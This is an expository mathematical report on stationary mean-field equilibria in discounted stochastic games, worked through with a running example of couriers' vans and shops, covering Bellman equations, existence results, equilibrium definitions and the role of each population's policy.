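# Stationary mean-field equilibria in discounted stochastic games

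## What is a discounted stochastic game with very many players?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of players who make decisions repeatedly while their situation changes, partly by chance and partly through their own choices. In a discounted stochastic game, each player tries to maximize the sum of their future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists applications including advertising, pricing and fisheries.

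A stochastic game with thousands of players is too large to write out in full. The usual simplification is a mean-field game, in which each player treats the others as a distribution, which gives the share of them in each state. If those shares stay constant over time, the player faces an ordinary one-person decision problem. A stationary mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a distribution such that the policy is optimal given the distribution, and the distribution stays constant when every player follows the policy.

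### One decision maker

The one-person problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose a courier has one van. Each week the van is either in good condition or worn, and the courier either drives it or leaves it at the garage for a service.

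| Van this week | Choice | Income | Van next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | drive | 12 | good with probability 3/4, worn with probability 1/4 |
| good | service | 0 | good |
| worn | drive | 5 | worn |
| worn | service | 0 | good |

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. It is stationary if it is the same every week. For example, "drive a good van, service a worn one" is a stationary policy with no randomness.

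The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t periods away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.8, income next week counts 80 percent as much as income today, and income ten weeks away about 11 percent as much. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite, so the courier's total discounted income can never exceed 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60. According to *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards*, discounting usually suits economic models, but long-run criteria such as the average reward are more appropriate for telecommunication networks, which run on much faster time scales.

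The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent who starts in state s and follows π. For the courier who services a worn van, the two values satisfy

V(good) = 12 + 0.8 × [¾ V(good) + ¼ V(worn)]

V(worn) = 0 + 0.8 × V(good)

and the solution is V(good) = 50, V(worn) = 40. These two lines are an instance of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which in general reads

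V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s') ].

Here r(s,a) is the reward and P(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s'. The value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted expected value of tomorrow's state. This gives one linear equation per state, and because the discount factor γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution.

To find the best policy, replace the average over actions by a maximum:

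V*(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V*(s') }.

The courier's values of 50 and 40 solve this equation too. Driving a worn van for one week and servicing it the week after would give 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 37, which is less than 40, and servicing a good van would give 40 instead of 50. A courier who never services the van does worse, with values of 42.5 for a good van and 25 for a worn one. If the courier is less patient, with γ below about 0.47, the 5 earned today outweighs the extra later income from a repaired van, and the best policy is to keep driving the worn van.

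The courier's best policy was stationary and picked one action per state. More generally, Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, point out that under suitable conditions a discounted problem whose rewards and transitions do not change over time has an optimal policy of this kind, which narrows the search considerably.

The optimality equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side, the Bellman operator, is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses for the value function closer together by a factor of γ or better. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their expected values at the next state also differ by at most d, since both are averages with the same weights. Today's reward is the same for both guesses, and discounting shrinks the gap to at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions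 cannot widen the gap, because if every action's score changes by at most γd, so does the best score. A contraction on a space like this one has a single fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess.

For the courier, we start from a guess of zero everywhere. The first round gives 12 for a good van and 5 for a worn one, and the second gives 20.2 and 9.6. The estimates rise towards 50 and 40. The error after n rounds is at most 50 × 0.8^n, which is below 0.6 after twenty rounds.

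### Several players

In a stochastic game, the players choose their actions simultaneously in every period, and each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state can depend on everyone's actions. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model with two opponents, and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

In Shapley's two-player game, one player's gain was the other's loss, and instead of a discount factor there was a positive chance that the game would end after each step. A reward that a player collects only if the game survives a step, with probability 0.8, has the same expected value as a certain reward discounted by γ = 0.8. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, goes through the proof in modern notation. Each state has a payoff table whose entries are today's payoff plus the expected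 value of the next state. The table's value is the amount that the first player can secure against any opponent. If no entry changes by more than d, the table's value changes by no more than d. So the argument from the one-person case still holds with this value in place of the maximum and 1 − s in place of γ, where s is the smallest chance of stopping. Both players then have optimal stationary strategies.

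This method no longer works when the players' interests are not opposed. The table for a state then holds a separate payoff for each player and may have several equilibria worth different amounts, so there is no single number to pass back to the previous period. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964), motivated by firms competing for a market, uses a fixed-point argument instead. If the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process, which has a unique optimal value by the contraction argument. The policies that attain this value are the player's best replies, and any mixture of them is also a best reply. Each combination of policies therefore maps to a convex set of combinations of best replies, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives a combination that lies in its own set. This combination is a Nash equilibrium because no player can gain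 by changing policy alone. Fink allowed each player a different discount factor, and noted that with one player the problem is ordinary dynamic programming.

Takahashi (1964) proved a closely related result in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, published in the same volume of the same Hiroshima journal. The set of states is again finite, but the players may have infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact and payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. Like Shapley, Takahashi used a chance of stopping in place of discounting. The two papers imply that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one equilibrium in stationary policies.

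Stationary equilibria are useful for three reasons, which Deng and colleagues cite from Solan and Vieille. They are conceptually simple, past play matters only through the current state, and no player relies on threats that it would not want to carry out. However, the theorem requires a finite number of players, so it does not imply that a very large population has an equilibrium with constant shares.

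### A hundred players

A stationary policy in Fink's sense specifies what a player does in each state of the game. When every player has their own state, the state of the game is the list of all the players' states. With 100 players and 10 possible states each, there are 10^100 such lists. Each player's value function is a table with that many entries, and adding one player makes the table ten times longer. Even 100 couriers with only two states each have 2^100 joint states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. An equilibrium still exists, but it is too large to write out as a table.

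Part of this enormous table is redundant if the players are interchangeable. In the games that Guo and Laurière consider, all players have the same transition rules and, in the main case, the same reward function, and they affect each other only through the empirical distribution, which records the share of players in each state or in each combination of state and action. For states alone, with N players, it is

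z^N(s) = (number of players in state s) / N.

Then only the number of couriers with worn vans matters, not which ones have them. For 100 couriers that leaves 101 cases. For 100 players with 10 states each, it leaves about 4.3 trillion, which is far fewer than 10^100 but still too many to handle, and the number keeps growing with the population.

The key step is to let the number of players go to infinity. Suppose the couriers all work in the same town and competition pushes prices down, so that a good van earns 20 minus 10 times the share of vans in good condition, while a worn van still earns 5. In a town of 100 couriers, one more good van lowers the income of a good van by 0.1; with 10,000 couriers, it lowers it by 0.001. Random fluctuations in the share also shrink. If each of N couriers drives a good van and services a worn one, and the vans wear out independently, the long-run share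 of good vans fluctuates around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4/√N, which is 0.04 for 100 couriers and 0.004 for 10,000. In the limit, the share is no longer random and no individual courier can influence it.

The model then needs only one typical member of the population, the representative agent, which faces a distribution z that it cannot influence. Its rewards r(s,a,z) and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a,z) may depend on z, but it only has to track its own state, so the table shrinks from 10^100 entries to 10. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that this also avoids having to construct a continuum of players with independent random shocks, which is technically awkward.

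A model can contain several large populations, such as couriers and the shops that hire them. Members of population j share the same rewards and transition rules, and the population has its own distribution z_j, policy π_j and value function V_j. Most of the formulas that follow have two populations, j and k.

### Constant shares, moving individuals

With an infinite population, z is no longer random, but it can still change over time. If z differs from week to week, so does the income from driving a good van. As Laurière and colleagues note, the best policy will then generally depend on the date, even when the reward function never changes. When z is constant, the representative agent faces a Markov decision process like the courier's and needs only a stationary policy.

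Players can keep changing state while the distribution of players over states stays constant. Suppose 800 of 1,000 couriers have good vans and 200 have worn ones, and all of them service their vans when needed. In an average week, 200 of the good vans (a quarter) wear out, and the 200 at the garage come back repaired. The shares are again 80 and 20 percent the next week, though 400 vans have changed condition. Each courier alternates between an average of four weeks on the road and one at the garage. Laurière and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, whose density can stay the same while every bird is flying.

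The town is also in equilibrium. With 80 percent of the vans in good condition, a good van earns 20 − 8 = 12, as in the table above, so a courier does best by servicing worn vans. If all couriers do so, the share stays at 80 percent. If every van in a very large town were new in the first week, the share of good vans would instead go from 100 percent to 75, then to about 81, then to just under 80, and would keep swinging by smaller and smaller amounts around 80 percent. Such a sequence of distributions over time is called a flow, and the steady state describes only the distribution where this flow settles.

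### Where the idea comes from

Economists studied such populations before the term "mean-field game" existed. "Anonymous Sequential Games", published by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal in 1988, has a continuum of players, and each player's payoff depends on its own state and action and on the distribution of everyone else's. Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model of an industry has a steady state in the sense described here, with firms entering, growing, shrinking and closing while the distribution of firm sizes stays the same. In 2008, Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy instead started from an industry with finitely many firms. In their "oblivious equilibrium", each firm acts on its own state and the long-run average state of the industry, ignoring what its rivals are doing at the moment.

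The name and much of the mathematics come from two groups who worked independently and published their main papers in 2006 and 2007: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in France, and Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé in Canada. They borrowed from statistical physics the idea of replacing many individual interactions with the interaction of one particle with an average field. They mostly worked in continuous time, where the model becomes a pair of coupled equations, one running backwards in time for the value function and one running forwards for the distribution. Laurière and colleagues credit Gomes and co-authors with the 2010 version in discrete time with finitely many states. In that version the backward equation is a Bellman equation, and the forward equation updates the distribution from one period to the next, as in the weekly example of the couriers' vans.

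## Which conditions define a stationary mean-field equilibrium?

The couriers' town is in equilibrium because servicing worn vans is optimal when 80 percent of vans are good, and servicing them keeps that share at 80 percent. In general, a policy π and a distribution z form a stationary mean-field equilibrium if π is optimal for each player when the population distribution stays at z, and z stays constant when everyone follows π.

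### One population

The best-reply condition is that, for every state x and every alternative policy π′,

V(x; π, z) ≥ V(x; π′, z).

Here V(x; π, z) is the value of following π from state x while the population has distribution z in every period. Under this condition, an agent who takes z as given cannot do better than π from any starting state. The same z appears on both sides because a single agent who switches policy is too small to change the population distribution.

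The consistency condition is that, for every state y,

z(y) = Σ_x Σ_a z(x) π(a|x) P(y|x,a,z).

Each term on the right-hand side is the share of players in state x, times the probability that a player in x chooses action a, times the probability that this action takes the player from x to y. The sum over all states x and actions a is the share of players who will be in y next period, and the condition requires it to equal the share in y now. Here z(x) is the share of players who might move from x, while the z inside P is the distribution of all players, which affects where each one goes.

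For the good vans the sum is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, as required.

The alternative π′ may also change from week to week. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (Neumann, 2019), which treats the continuous-time version, explicitly requires π to be optimal among all policies, not only the stationary ones. This is no stricter than requiring optimality among stationary policies, since some stationary policy is always optimal against a constant z.

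### Two populations

Ghosh and Aggarwal (2020), in *Model Free Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Stationary Mean field Equilibrium*, extend the definition to two types of agents, such as the defenders and attackers of computer systems. An equilibrium now has four parts, π_1, π_2, z_1 and z_2. For each population j, every state x and every alternative π_j′,

V_j(x; π_j, z_1, z_2) ≥ V_j(x; π_j′, z_1, z_2),

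and for every state y,

z_j(y) = Σ_x Σ_a z_j(x) π_j(a|x) P_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2).

The consistency condition has the same form as before, but now applies to each population separately. The share of population j in state y equals the sum, over all states x and actions a, of the product of three factors: the share of population j in x, the probability that its members choose a there, and the probability that they then move to y. This last probability can depend on both populations' distributions, so attackers can affect how quickly the defenders' systems become vulnerable.

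Let us add shops to the couriers' town. Each week a shop is either busy or quiet, and a quiet shop can advertise.

| Shop this week | Choice | Income | Shop next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| busy | none needed | 10 × share of good vans | busy with probability 3/4, quiet with probability 1/4 |
| quiet | advertise | −1 | busy with probability 1/4, quiet with probability 3/4 |
| quiet | do nothing | 0 | quiet |

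Busy shops also create work for couriers, so a good van now earns 10, plus 20 times the share of busy shops, minus 10 times the share of good vans. The rest of the couriers' table stays the same, and γ is 0.8 for everyone.

In one equilibrium, couriers service worn vans, quiet shops advertise, 80 percent of the vans are good and 50 percent of the shops are busy. A good van earns 10 + 10 − 8 = 12, the same income as in the original table, so servicing worn vans is still a best reply. A busy shop earns 8, and solving the shops' two Bellman equations gives values of 25 for a busy shop and 10 for a quiet one. A quiet shop that skips one week of advertising gets 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than the 10 it gets by advertising. The share of busy shops stays at 50 percent because 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.5.

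I only compared advertising with skipping a single week, which is enough to rule out gains from skipping for longer. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) defines equilibrium by requiring that no agent, in any state, gains by departing from the policy for one period. It then proves that, under this condition, no agent gains by abandoning the policy altogether.

In some models, rewards depend on the other players' actions, such as the prices that firms set, as well as on their states. For these models, Ghosh and Aggarwal add another consistency condition, which requires the distribution of actions to be the one that the policies and state distributions produce.

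### The equilibrium as a fixed point

Let B(z) be the set of best replies to z, and let M(π) be the set of distributions that satisfy the consistency condition for π. With two populations, z stands for the pair (z_1, z_2) and π for the pair of policies. An equilibrium is then a π in B(z) together with a z in M(π), and we can eliminate either one:

- z is a fixed point of the map that goes from a distribution to its best replies, and from these to the distributions they produce: z ∈ M(B(z)).
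- π is a fixed point of the map that goes from a policy to the distributions it produces, and from these to their best replies: π ∈ B(M(π)).

I write "∈" instead of "=" because both B and M can return more than one answer.

To see this for B, suppose demand in the one-population town is weaker, so that a good van earns only 13.5 minus 10 times the share of good vans. With γ = 0.8, servicing a worn van is better than driving it if a good van earns more than 7.5, and worse if it earns less. The two choices are worth the same at 7.5, which is what a good van earns when 60 percent of the vans are good.

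| Share of good vans | Best reply for a worn van | Share of good vans this produces |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | service | 0.8 |
| exactly 0.6 | any mixture | anything from 0 to 0.8 |
| above 0.6 | drive | 0 |

If every courier services worn vans, the share of good vans settles at 80 percent and servicing is no longer worthwhile. If no courier does, every van ends up worn and servicing is very worthwhile. The only equilibrium is in the middle row, where 60 percent of the vans are good and couriers service a worn van with probability 3/8. Each week 0.6 × 1/4 = 15 percent of all vans wear out and 0.4 × 3/8 = 15 percent are repaired, so the share stays constant. If we had made B single-valued by picking one action whenever there is a tie, the map would jump from 0.8 to 0 without its output ever equaling its input, and we would find no equilibrium.

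Ties like this are hard to avoid. Neumann shows that with finitely many states and actions, either two actions tie for some distribution, or the same action is best whatever the population does. Values change continuously with z, so the distributions for which a given pure policy (one without randomness) is optimal form a closed set. These sets together cover the space of all distributions, which is connected, so if more than one is nonempty, at least two must overlap, which gives a tie. The original town, where a good van always earns at least 10, falls into the second, trivial case because servicing is always best.

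M can return several distributions for two reasons. First, a policy may keep groups of players apart forever. If couriers service good vans and drive worn ones, no van ever changes condition, so every distribution is stationary. Second, the transition probabilities may depend on z, which makes the consistency condition nonlinear. Suppose healthy people fall ill with a probability equal to half the share who are ill, and ill people recover with probability 1/4. The share of ill people then stays constant at zero and also at one half, where a fraction 0.5 × 0.25 of the population falls ill and the same fraction recovers.

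Neumann defines an equilibrium as a pair because neither the policy nor the distribution determines the other. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) adds that the definition doesn't explain everything players have to agree on. If a policy has several stationary distributions, all players must expect the same one. If a distribution has several best replies, they must all use the one that reproduces it. In the town with weak demand, a single courier does equally well servicing worn vans always, never, or with probability 3/8, but the equilibrium no longer holds if everyone always services them.

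Authors also differ in how they build the second half of the loop. Ghosh and Aggarwal take the best replies to z and move the population forward by one period. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* keeps z fixed inside the transition probabilities and looks for a distribution that these probabilities leave unchanged. Starting from a share of 0.5 in the original town, the first method gives 0.875 and the second gives 0.8. Both methods have the same fixed points, because a distribution that does not change in one period stays unchanged in later periods.

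### What changes if the population is still moving

In a time-varying equilibrium, the starting distribution z_0 is part of the problem. The unknowns are a whole sequence of policies π_0, π_1, π_2, … and a whole sequence of distributions z_1, z_2, …. The policies must maximise the representative agent's discounted reward against this flow, and in every period

z_{t+1}(y) = Σ_x Σ_a z_t(x) π_t(a|x) P(y|x,a,z_t).

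A non-stationary equilibrium is much harder to solve for. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025) point out in *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* that the policy at time t depends on all future values and all past distributions, so infinitely many equations must be solved at once.

A stationary equilibrium consists of one policy and one distribution. The initial distribution must solve the equilibrium equations, so we cannot choose it in advance. For example, we cannot ask for the stationary equilibrium of a town where every van is new. *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time* (2025), on economic models of households that differ in their savings, also describes the initial condition as part of the solution.

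A stationary equilibrium (π, z) is also a time-varying one if the population starts exactly at z. If z_t = z and π_t = π for all t, the equation for z_{t+1} becomes the consistency condition, which (π, z) satisfies. The agent faces the same rewards and transition probabilities in every period, so π is optimal even among policies that vary over time. *Infinite Horizon Mean-Field Terminal Value Problem* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) defines a stationary equilibrium as a time-varying one in which neither the policy nor the distribution ever changes.

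If the original town starts with only new vans, the share of good vans swings around 80 percent before settling there. Servicing worn vans is the best reply in every week of this flow, so the time-varying equilibrium has a constant policy but a changing distribution. Some authors would call this stationary too. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses "stationary equilibrium" to mean one with a constant strategy, even though the population still evolves from a given start. In this report, the distribution must also be constant.

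Laurière and colleagues describe a compromise between the two notions. Players react to a single distribution, as in the stationary case, but this distribution is a discounted average of the whole flow from a given start, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t on period t. For the town that starts with new vans, this average has about 83 percent good vans instead of 80. The equilibrium still depends on the start, but a stationary policy is enough.

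### Optimal from which states?

The best-reply condition above covers every starting state. Many authors use a weaker one, in which the agent starts in a random state with distribution z, and π only has to maximise the average

Σ_x z(x) V(x; π, z).

Laurière and colleagues define the stationary equilibrium this way. So do Kato and Kobayashi (2026) in *Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium*, where the players are moving cells and the distribution is their density at each location. Ghosh and Aggarwal define the equilibrium with the stronger condition but compute it with the weaker one, because it is hard to check optimality from each state separately.

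The two versions agree in every state that has players. Some stationary policy is optimal from all states, so if π did worse than that policy from a state with a positive share of players, it would also do worse on average. The weaker version does not constrain π in states with z(x) = 0, because consistency implies that players who follow π never enter those states, and so what π prescribes there does not affect the average.

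Suppose demand falls so far that a good van earns only 6 minus 10 times the share of good vans. In equilibrium every van is worn and couriers keep driving them, because even the only good van in town would earn less than 7.5. A policy of driving worn vans and leaving good ones at the garage every week passes the weaker test, since nobody has a good van. But a courier who inherited a good van would earn nothing forever under this policy, while driving it every week, even after it wears out, is worth 27.5.

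The weaker definition allows more policies than the stronger one but no additional distributions. If we replace the policy in the empty states of any weaker equilibrium with an optimal one, z stays the same because nobody visits these states, and the result is an equilibrium in the stronger sense. The two definitions coincide if every policy leads players through all states, because then no state is empty. Neumann remarks that a stationary policy is optimal for one starting distribution if and only if it is optimal for all of them. The town of worn vans is a counterexample, so the remark needs the condition that the starting distribution gives every state some weight.

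Averaging over starting states can matter even for occupied states if the search covers only some policies. In Ghosh and Aggarwal's cyber-security example, two parameters describe each population's policy, although there are eleven states. The policy that is best on average within this restricted set may not be the best from any particular state.

Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, average in a different order. They first compute how much an agent could gain by deviating from each starting state, and then average these gains over the starting distribution. An equilibrium is a set of policies for which this average is zero, so no player in any occupied state can gain by deviating. Their model has a finite horizon and a given starting distribution, but the same definition works for a constant distribution. The order makes no difference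 if one policy is optimal from almost every occupied state.

### Folding two populations into one

Formally, the definition for one population also covers two. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, explains how to turn several populations into one by making the type part of the state. The couriers and shops then form one population with four states: courier with a good van, courier with a worn van, busy shop and quiet shop. A single policy covers all four, and the probability of moving from a courier state to a shop state is zero.

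Suppose we want exactly 100 couriers in a game with finitely many players. If each player's initial state, including the type, is random, then the number of couriers is random too. In the mean-field limit, the share of each type is exactly its probability, so this problem disappears.

Laurière's games start from a given distribution, which also sets the share p_j of each type. A stationary equilibrium has no given initial distribution, so the shares must be set some other way, and the consistency condition cannot set them. In the folded game, the share of players who are of type j and in state x is p_j z_j(x). Summing the consistency condition over all the couriers' states shows only that the share of couriers is the same next week as this week, which is true for any share because nobody changes type.

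If half the players are couriers, the four shares in our example are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. If a tenth are couriers, they are 0.08, 0.02, 0.45 and 0.45. Both distributions are stationary and give equilibria, because incomes in the example depend only on the shares within each population. The folded game therefore has a family of equilibria, and the modeller must choose each population's share of the players. If a van's income depended on the number of couriers per shop, this choice could change incomes and perhaps policies. Cont and Hu set each population's weight to its actual fraction of the players from the start.

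### Without a discount factor

Some models replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per period. This changes only the meaning of "optimal" in the definition. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) still requires a policy that is optimal given the distribution and a distribution that stays constant under the policy. The usual Bellman equation relies on discounting, so Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026) add assumptions. One is that there is a minimum chance of reaching certain states next period, whatever the current state, action and distribution.

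Laurière and colleagues expect the discounted equilibrium to approach the long-run-average one as γ approaches 1, and they cite work on this for continuous models. We can check this in the town with weak demand. Always servicing worn vans earns an average of 0.8 times a good van's income per week, and never servicing them earns 5. The two policies therefore earn the same when a good van earns 6.25, which happens when 72.5 percent of the vans are good. With discounting, they are equal when a good van earns 5/γ + 1.25, which falls to 6.25 as γ rises to 1. The equilibrium share of good vans is 60 percent for γ = 0.8, about 70 percent for γ = 0.95 and 72 percent for γ = 0.99.

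## Why does the other population's policy drop out of the value function?

In the definition of equilibrium, the value V_j(x; π_j, z_1, z_2) depends on both populations' distributions but only on population j's own policy. Suppose half of the shops are busy because quiet shops advertise. A courier deciding whether to service a worn van needs to know that half of the shops are busy, but doesn't need to know about the advertising. The shops' policy affects the courier only through the shares of busy and quiet shops, so a courier who knows these shares for every week gains nothing from also knowing the policy.

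We can see which assumptions this argument needs by starting with a game that has few players and removing the other players' policies step by step.

### A few players

Let s be the list of all players' states. If player i follows the policy π_i, then

V_i(s) = Σ_a π_i(a|s) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P_i(s_i'|s,a) × Π_{m≠i} p_m(s_m'|s) × V_i(s') ],

where p_m(s_m'|s) = Σ_b π_m(b|s) P_m(s_m'|s,b) is the probability that player m moves to state s_m'. Player i's future rewards depend on where the others will be, and this depends on what they do today, so every other player's policy appears in the formula. Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, write down a similar system for games with finitely many periods, in which players choose their transition probabilities directly. Each player's equation contains the product of all the others'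 choices.

In a town with one courier and one shop, and the same incomes and transition probabilities as before, the share of busy shops is either 0 or 1. The share of good vans is also 0 or 1, and it depends only on the courier's own van. A good van therefore earns 20 when the shop is busy and nothing when it is quiet. Starting from a good van and a quiet shop, the courier's value is about 29.3 if the shop advertises whenever it is quiet. If the shop never advertises, the value is 12.5, because the courier earns nothing until the van wears out and then earns 5 a week.

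Replacing the shop's policy with the probability that the shop is busy in each future week would not help. When the shop advertises, the courier's best choice is to drive a good van in busy weeks and leave it at the garage in quiet ones. The courier's income then depends on how the van's condition and the shop's state vary together, which cannot be worked out from these probabilities.

### Many players

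If the players within each population are interchangeable, player i only needs to track the distributions. With finitely many players, next week's distribution is still random. Höfer and colleagues describe it as a sum of multinomial draws, one for each state, because players in each state choose their next states independently. Player i's expected value is an average over all possible distributions for next week.

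As the population grows, the randomness averages out, as it did for the couriers' vans. In the limit, next week's distribution is exactly

z_k'(y) = Σ_x Σ_b z_k(x) π_k(b|x) P_k(y|x,b,z_1,z_2),

and the representative agent's value, as a function of its own state and the two current distributions, satisfies

V_j(x,z_1,z_2) = max_a { r_j(x,a,z_1,z_2) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) V_j(y,z_1',z_2') }.

Höfer and colleagues call the finite-horizon version of this equation the master equation. The agent's action a affects its own reward and its own next state y, but not z_1' or z_2', because one agent is too small to move them. The policy π_k no longer appears in the rewards or in the agent's transition probabilities. It enters the equation only through z_k', where it determines next week's distribution.

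### When the whole flow is known

Now suppose the agent knows both distributions in every future week. It no longer needs π_k to predict them, and the equation becomes

V_{j,t}(x) = max_a { r_j(x,a,z_{1,t},z_{2,t}) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,z_{1,t},z_{2,t}) V_{j,t+1}(y) }.

The other population's policy drops out of the value function even though the distributions still change over time. *Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Problems* (2019) uses this fact to set up a two-population game in continuous time. It fixes two deterministic flows and then solves a separate control problem for each population.

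Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, build the same fact into their notation. They write W(π^0, m) for the discounted cost of a single player who uses π^0 against a flow m, and define the cost of using π^0 against a population that uses π as

V(π^0, π) = W(π^0, m^π),

where m^π is the flow that π generates. Two population policies with the same flow therefore cost the single player exactly the same. This also holds for the player's own population. The π_j that other couriers follow matters to one courier only through z_j, even if the courier happens to follow the same policy.

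The time index t remains because today's distributions do not determine the value. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) prove this with a two-period game in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*. Two population policies agree on everything that matters in the first period but lead to different conditions in the second, so the same action in the same state has a different value under each.

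In the couriers' original town, for example, if every van is new in the first week, a good van earns 10 that week, 12.5 the next and about 11.9 the week after, as the share of good vans swings towards 80 percent. The value of a good van in the first week is then about 48.2. If the share stayed at 100 percent, a good van would earn 10 every week and its value would be only 41.7, even though the distribution in the first week is the same.

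So "the value as a function of x and z" can mean two things. In the master equation, z is the population's initial distribution, which then evolves, while in the definition of a stationary equilibrium, z stays fixed over time. The two functions agree when the population's policy keeps z fixed, as it does in equilibrium.

### When the distributions are constant

Suppose that z_{1,t} = z_1 and z_{2,t} = z_2 in every week. The value of following a stationary policy π_j from state x is

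V_j(x) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_j(x_t,a_t,z_1,z_2) | x_0 = x ].

We can split off the first week's reward. What remains is γ times the expected discounted sum of rewards from next week's state y. Next week the agent faces the same z_1 and z_2 and follows the same π_j, so this remaining sum is V_j(y), the same function as before at another state. This gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V_j(x) = Σ_a π_j(a|x) [ r_j(x,a,z_1,z_2) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) V_j(y) ].

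For the best reply, the maximum replaces the average over actions:

V_j(x) = max_a { r_j(x,a,z_1,z_2) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) V_j(y) }.

It is often useful to keep the value of each action separate. The Q-function gives the value of taking action a now and following π_j afterwards:

Q_j(x,a) = r_j(x,a,z_1,z_2) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) V_j(y).

Then V_j(x) = Σ_a π_j(a|x) Q_j(x,a), and π_j is a best reply if it only uses actions with the highest Q_j(x,a) in each state. The 37 and 40 that we compared for a worn van, and the 8 and 10 for a quiet shop, are Q-values. For the best reply, the Q-function satisfies its own equation,

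Q_j(x,a) = r_j(x,a,z_1,z_2) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) max_b Q_j(y,b),

which is the starting point for methods that learn from observed rewards and transitions.

For any pair of distributions (z_1, z_2), including those that no policy of either population could produce, these are the equations of an ordinary one-person problem. The contraction argument therefore applies, and each equation has exactly one solution.

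The time index drops out only if the distributions, the rules and the discount factor are all constant and the game never ends. In a game with a last week, the value depends on how many weeks are left. For example, the courier's estimates after one and two rounds of the earlier calculation are the values with one and two weeks to go. *Local Turnpike Stability for Two-Population Second-Order Mean-Field Game Systems* (2026) has an example without discounting, where each population's long-run solution combines a constant distribution with a value that contains the term λ_i(T − t), the long-run average cost per unit of time multiplied by the time left.

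### Which assumption does what?

Ghosh and Aggarwal also leave π_k out of the value function, but for a different reason. They argue that the other type's policy does not matter in equilibrium "since the population distribution is constant". Their conclusion is right for the model they discuss, but the constant distribution is not why π_k drops out.

| Assumption | What it removes from the agent's equation |
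|---|---|
| Others affect the agent only through z_1 and z_2 | everyone else's individual states and actions |
| One agent cannot move z_1 or z_2 | any effect of the agent's own action on next week's distributions |
| The agent knows the whole flow in advance | the policies that generate the flow, including π_k |
| The flow is constant and the game never ends | the time index |

The other population's policy, π_k, drops out even when the distributions change over time, because the equation for that case doesn't contain it. Ghosh and Aggarwal's definition for moving populations lists both policies and the entire sequences z_1 and z_2 as arguments of the value function, so π_k is redundant there.

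A constant distribution isn't enough to make the other population's policy drop out either. Suppose a third of the customers live in each of three districts around a lake, and every customer moves one district clockwise each week. The distribution never changes, and it wouldn't change if they all moved anticlockwise instead. But if couriers drive clockwise and get stuck behind customers going the same way, the couriers' value function depends on which way the customers move.

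The remark is correct if we read it as assuming that the agent knows only today's distribution. The agent then generally needs π_k to work out tomorrow's distribution, but if the distribution is constant, z_k alone can replace the policy.

### Two ways to change the other policy

Saying that π_k "has no effect" on V_j can mean two things, and only one of them is true.

If we change π_k and hold z_k fixed, V_j does not change. The customers around the lake show that π_k can change while z_k stays fixed. If couriers care only about how many customers are in each district, they are equally well off whichever way the customers go round. Laurière and colleagues point out that many policies can generate the same distribution, which also makes it hard to recover a policy from the distribution alone.

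If we change π_k and let z_k respond, V_j generally does change. For example, if quiet shops stopped advertising, the share of busy shops would fall from one half to zero and good vans would earn less. Let θ be a number that describes the other population's policy, such as the probability that a quiet shop advertises. As long as everything varies smoothly, and with z_j held fixed for simplicity,

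dV_j/dθ = Σ_y (∂V_j/∂z_k(y)) × (dz_k(y)/dθ).

θ affects V_j only through z_k, so its direct effect is zero and has no separate term. The total effect is also zero if the policy change leaves z_k unchanged, or if population j's rewards and transitions do not depend on z_k.

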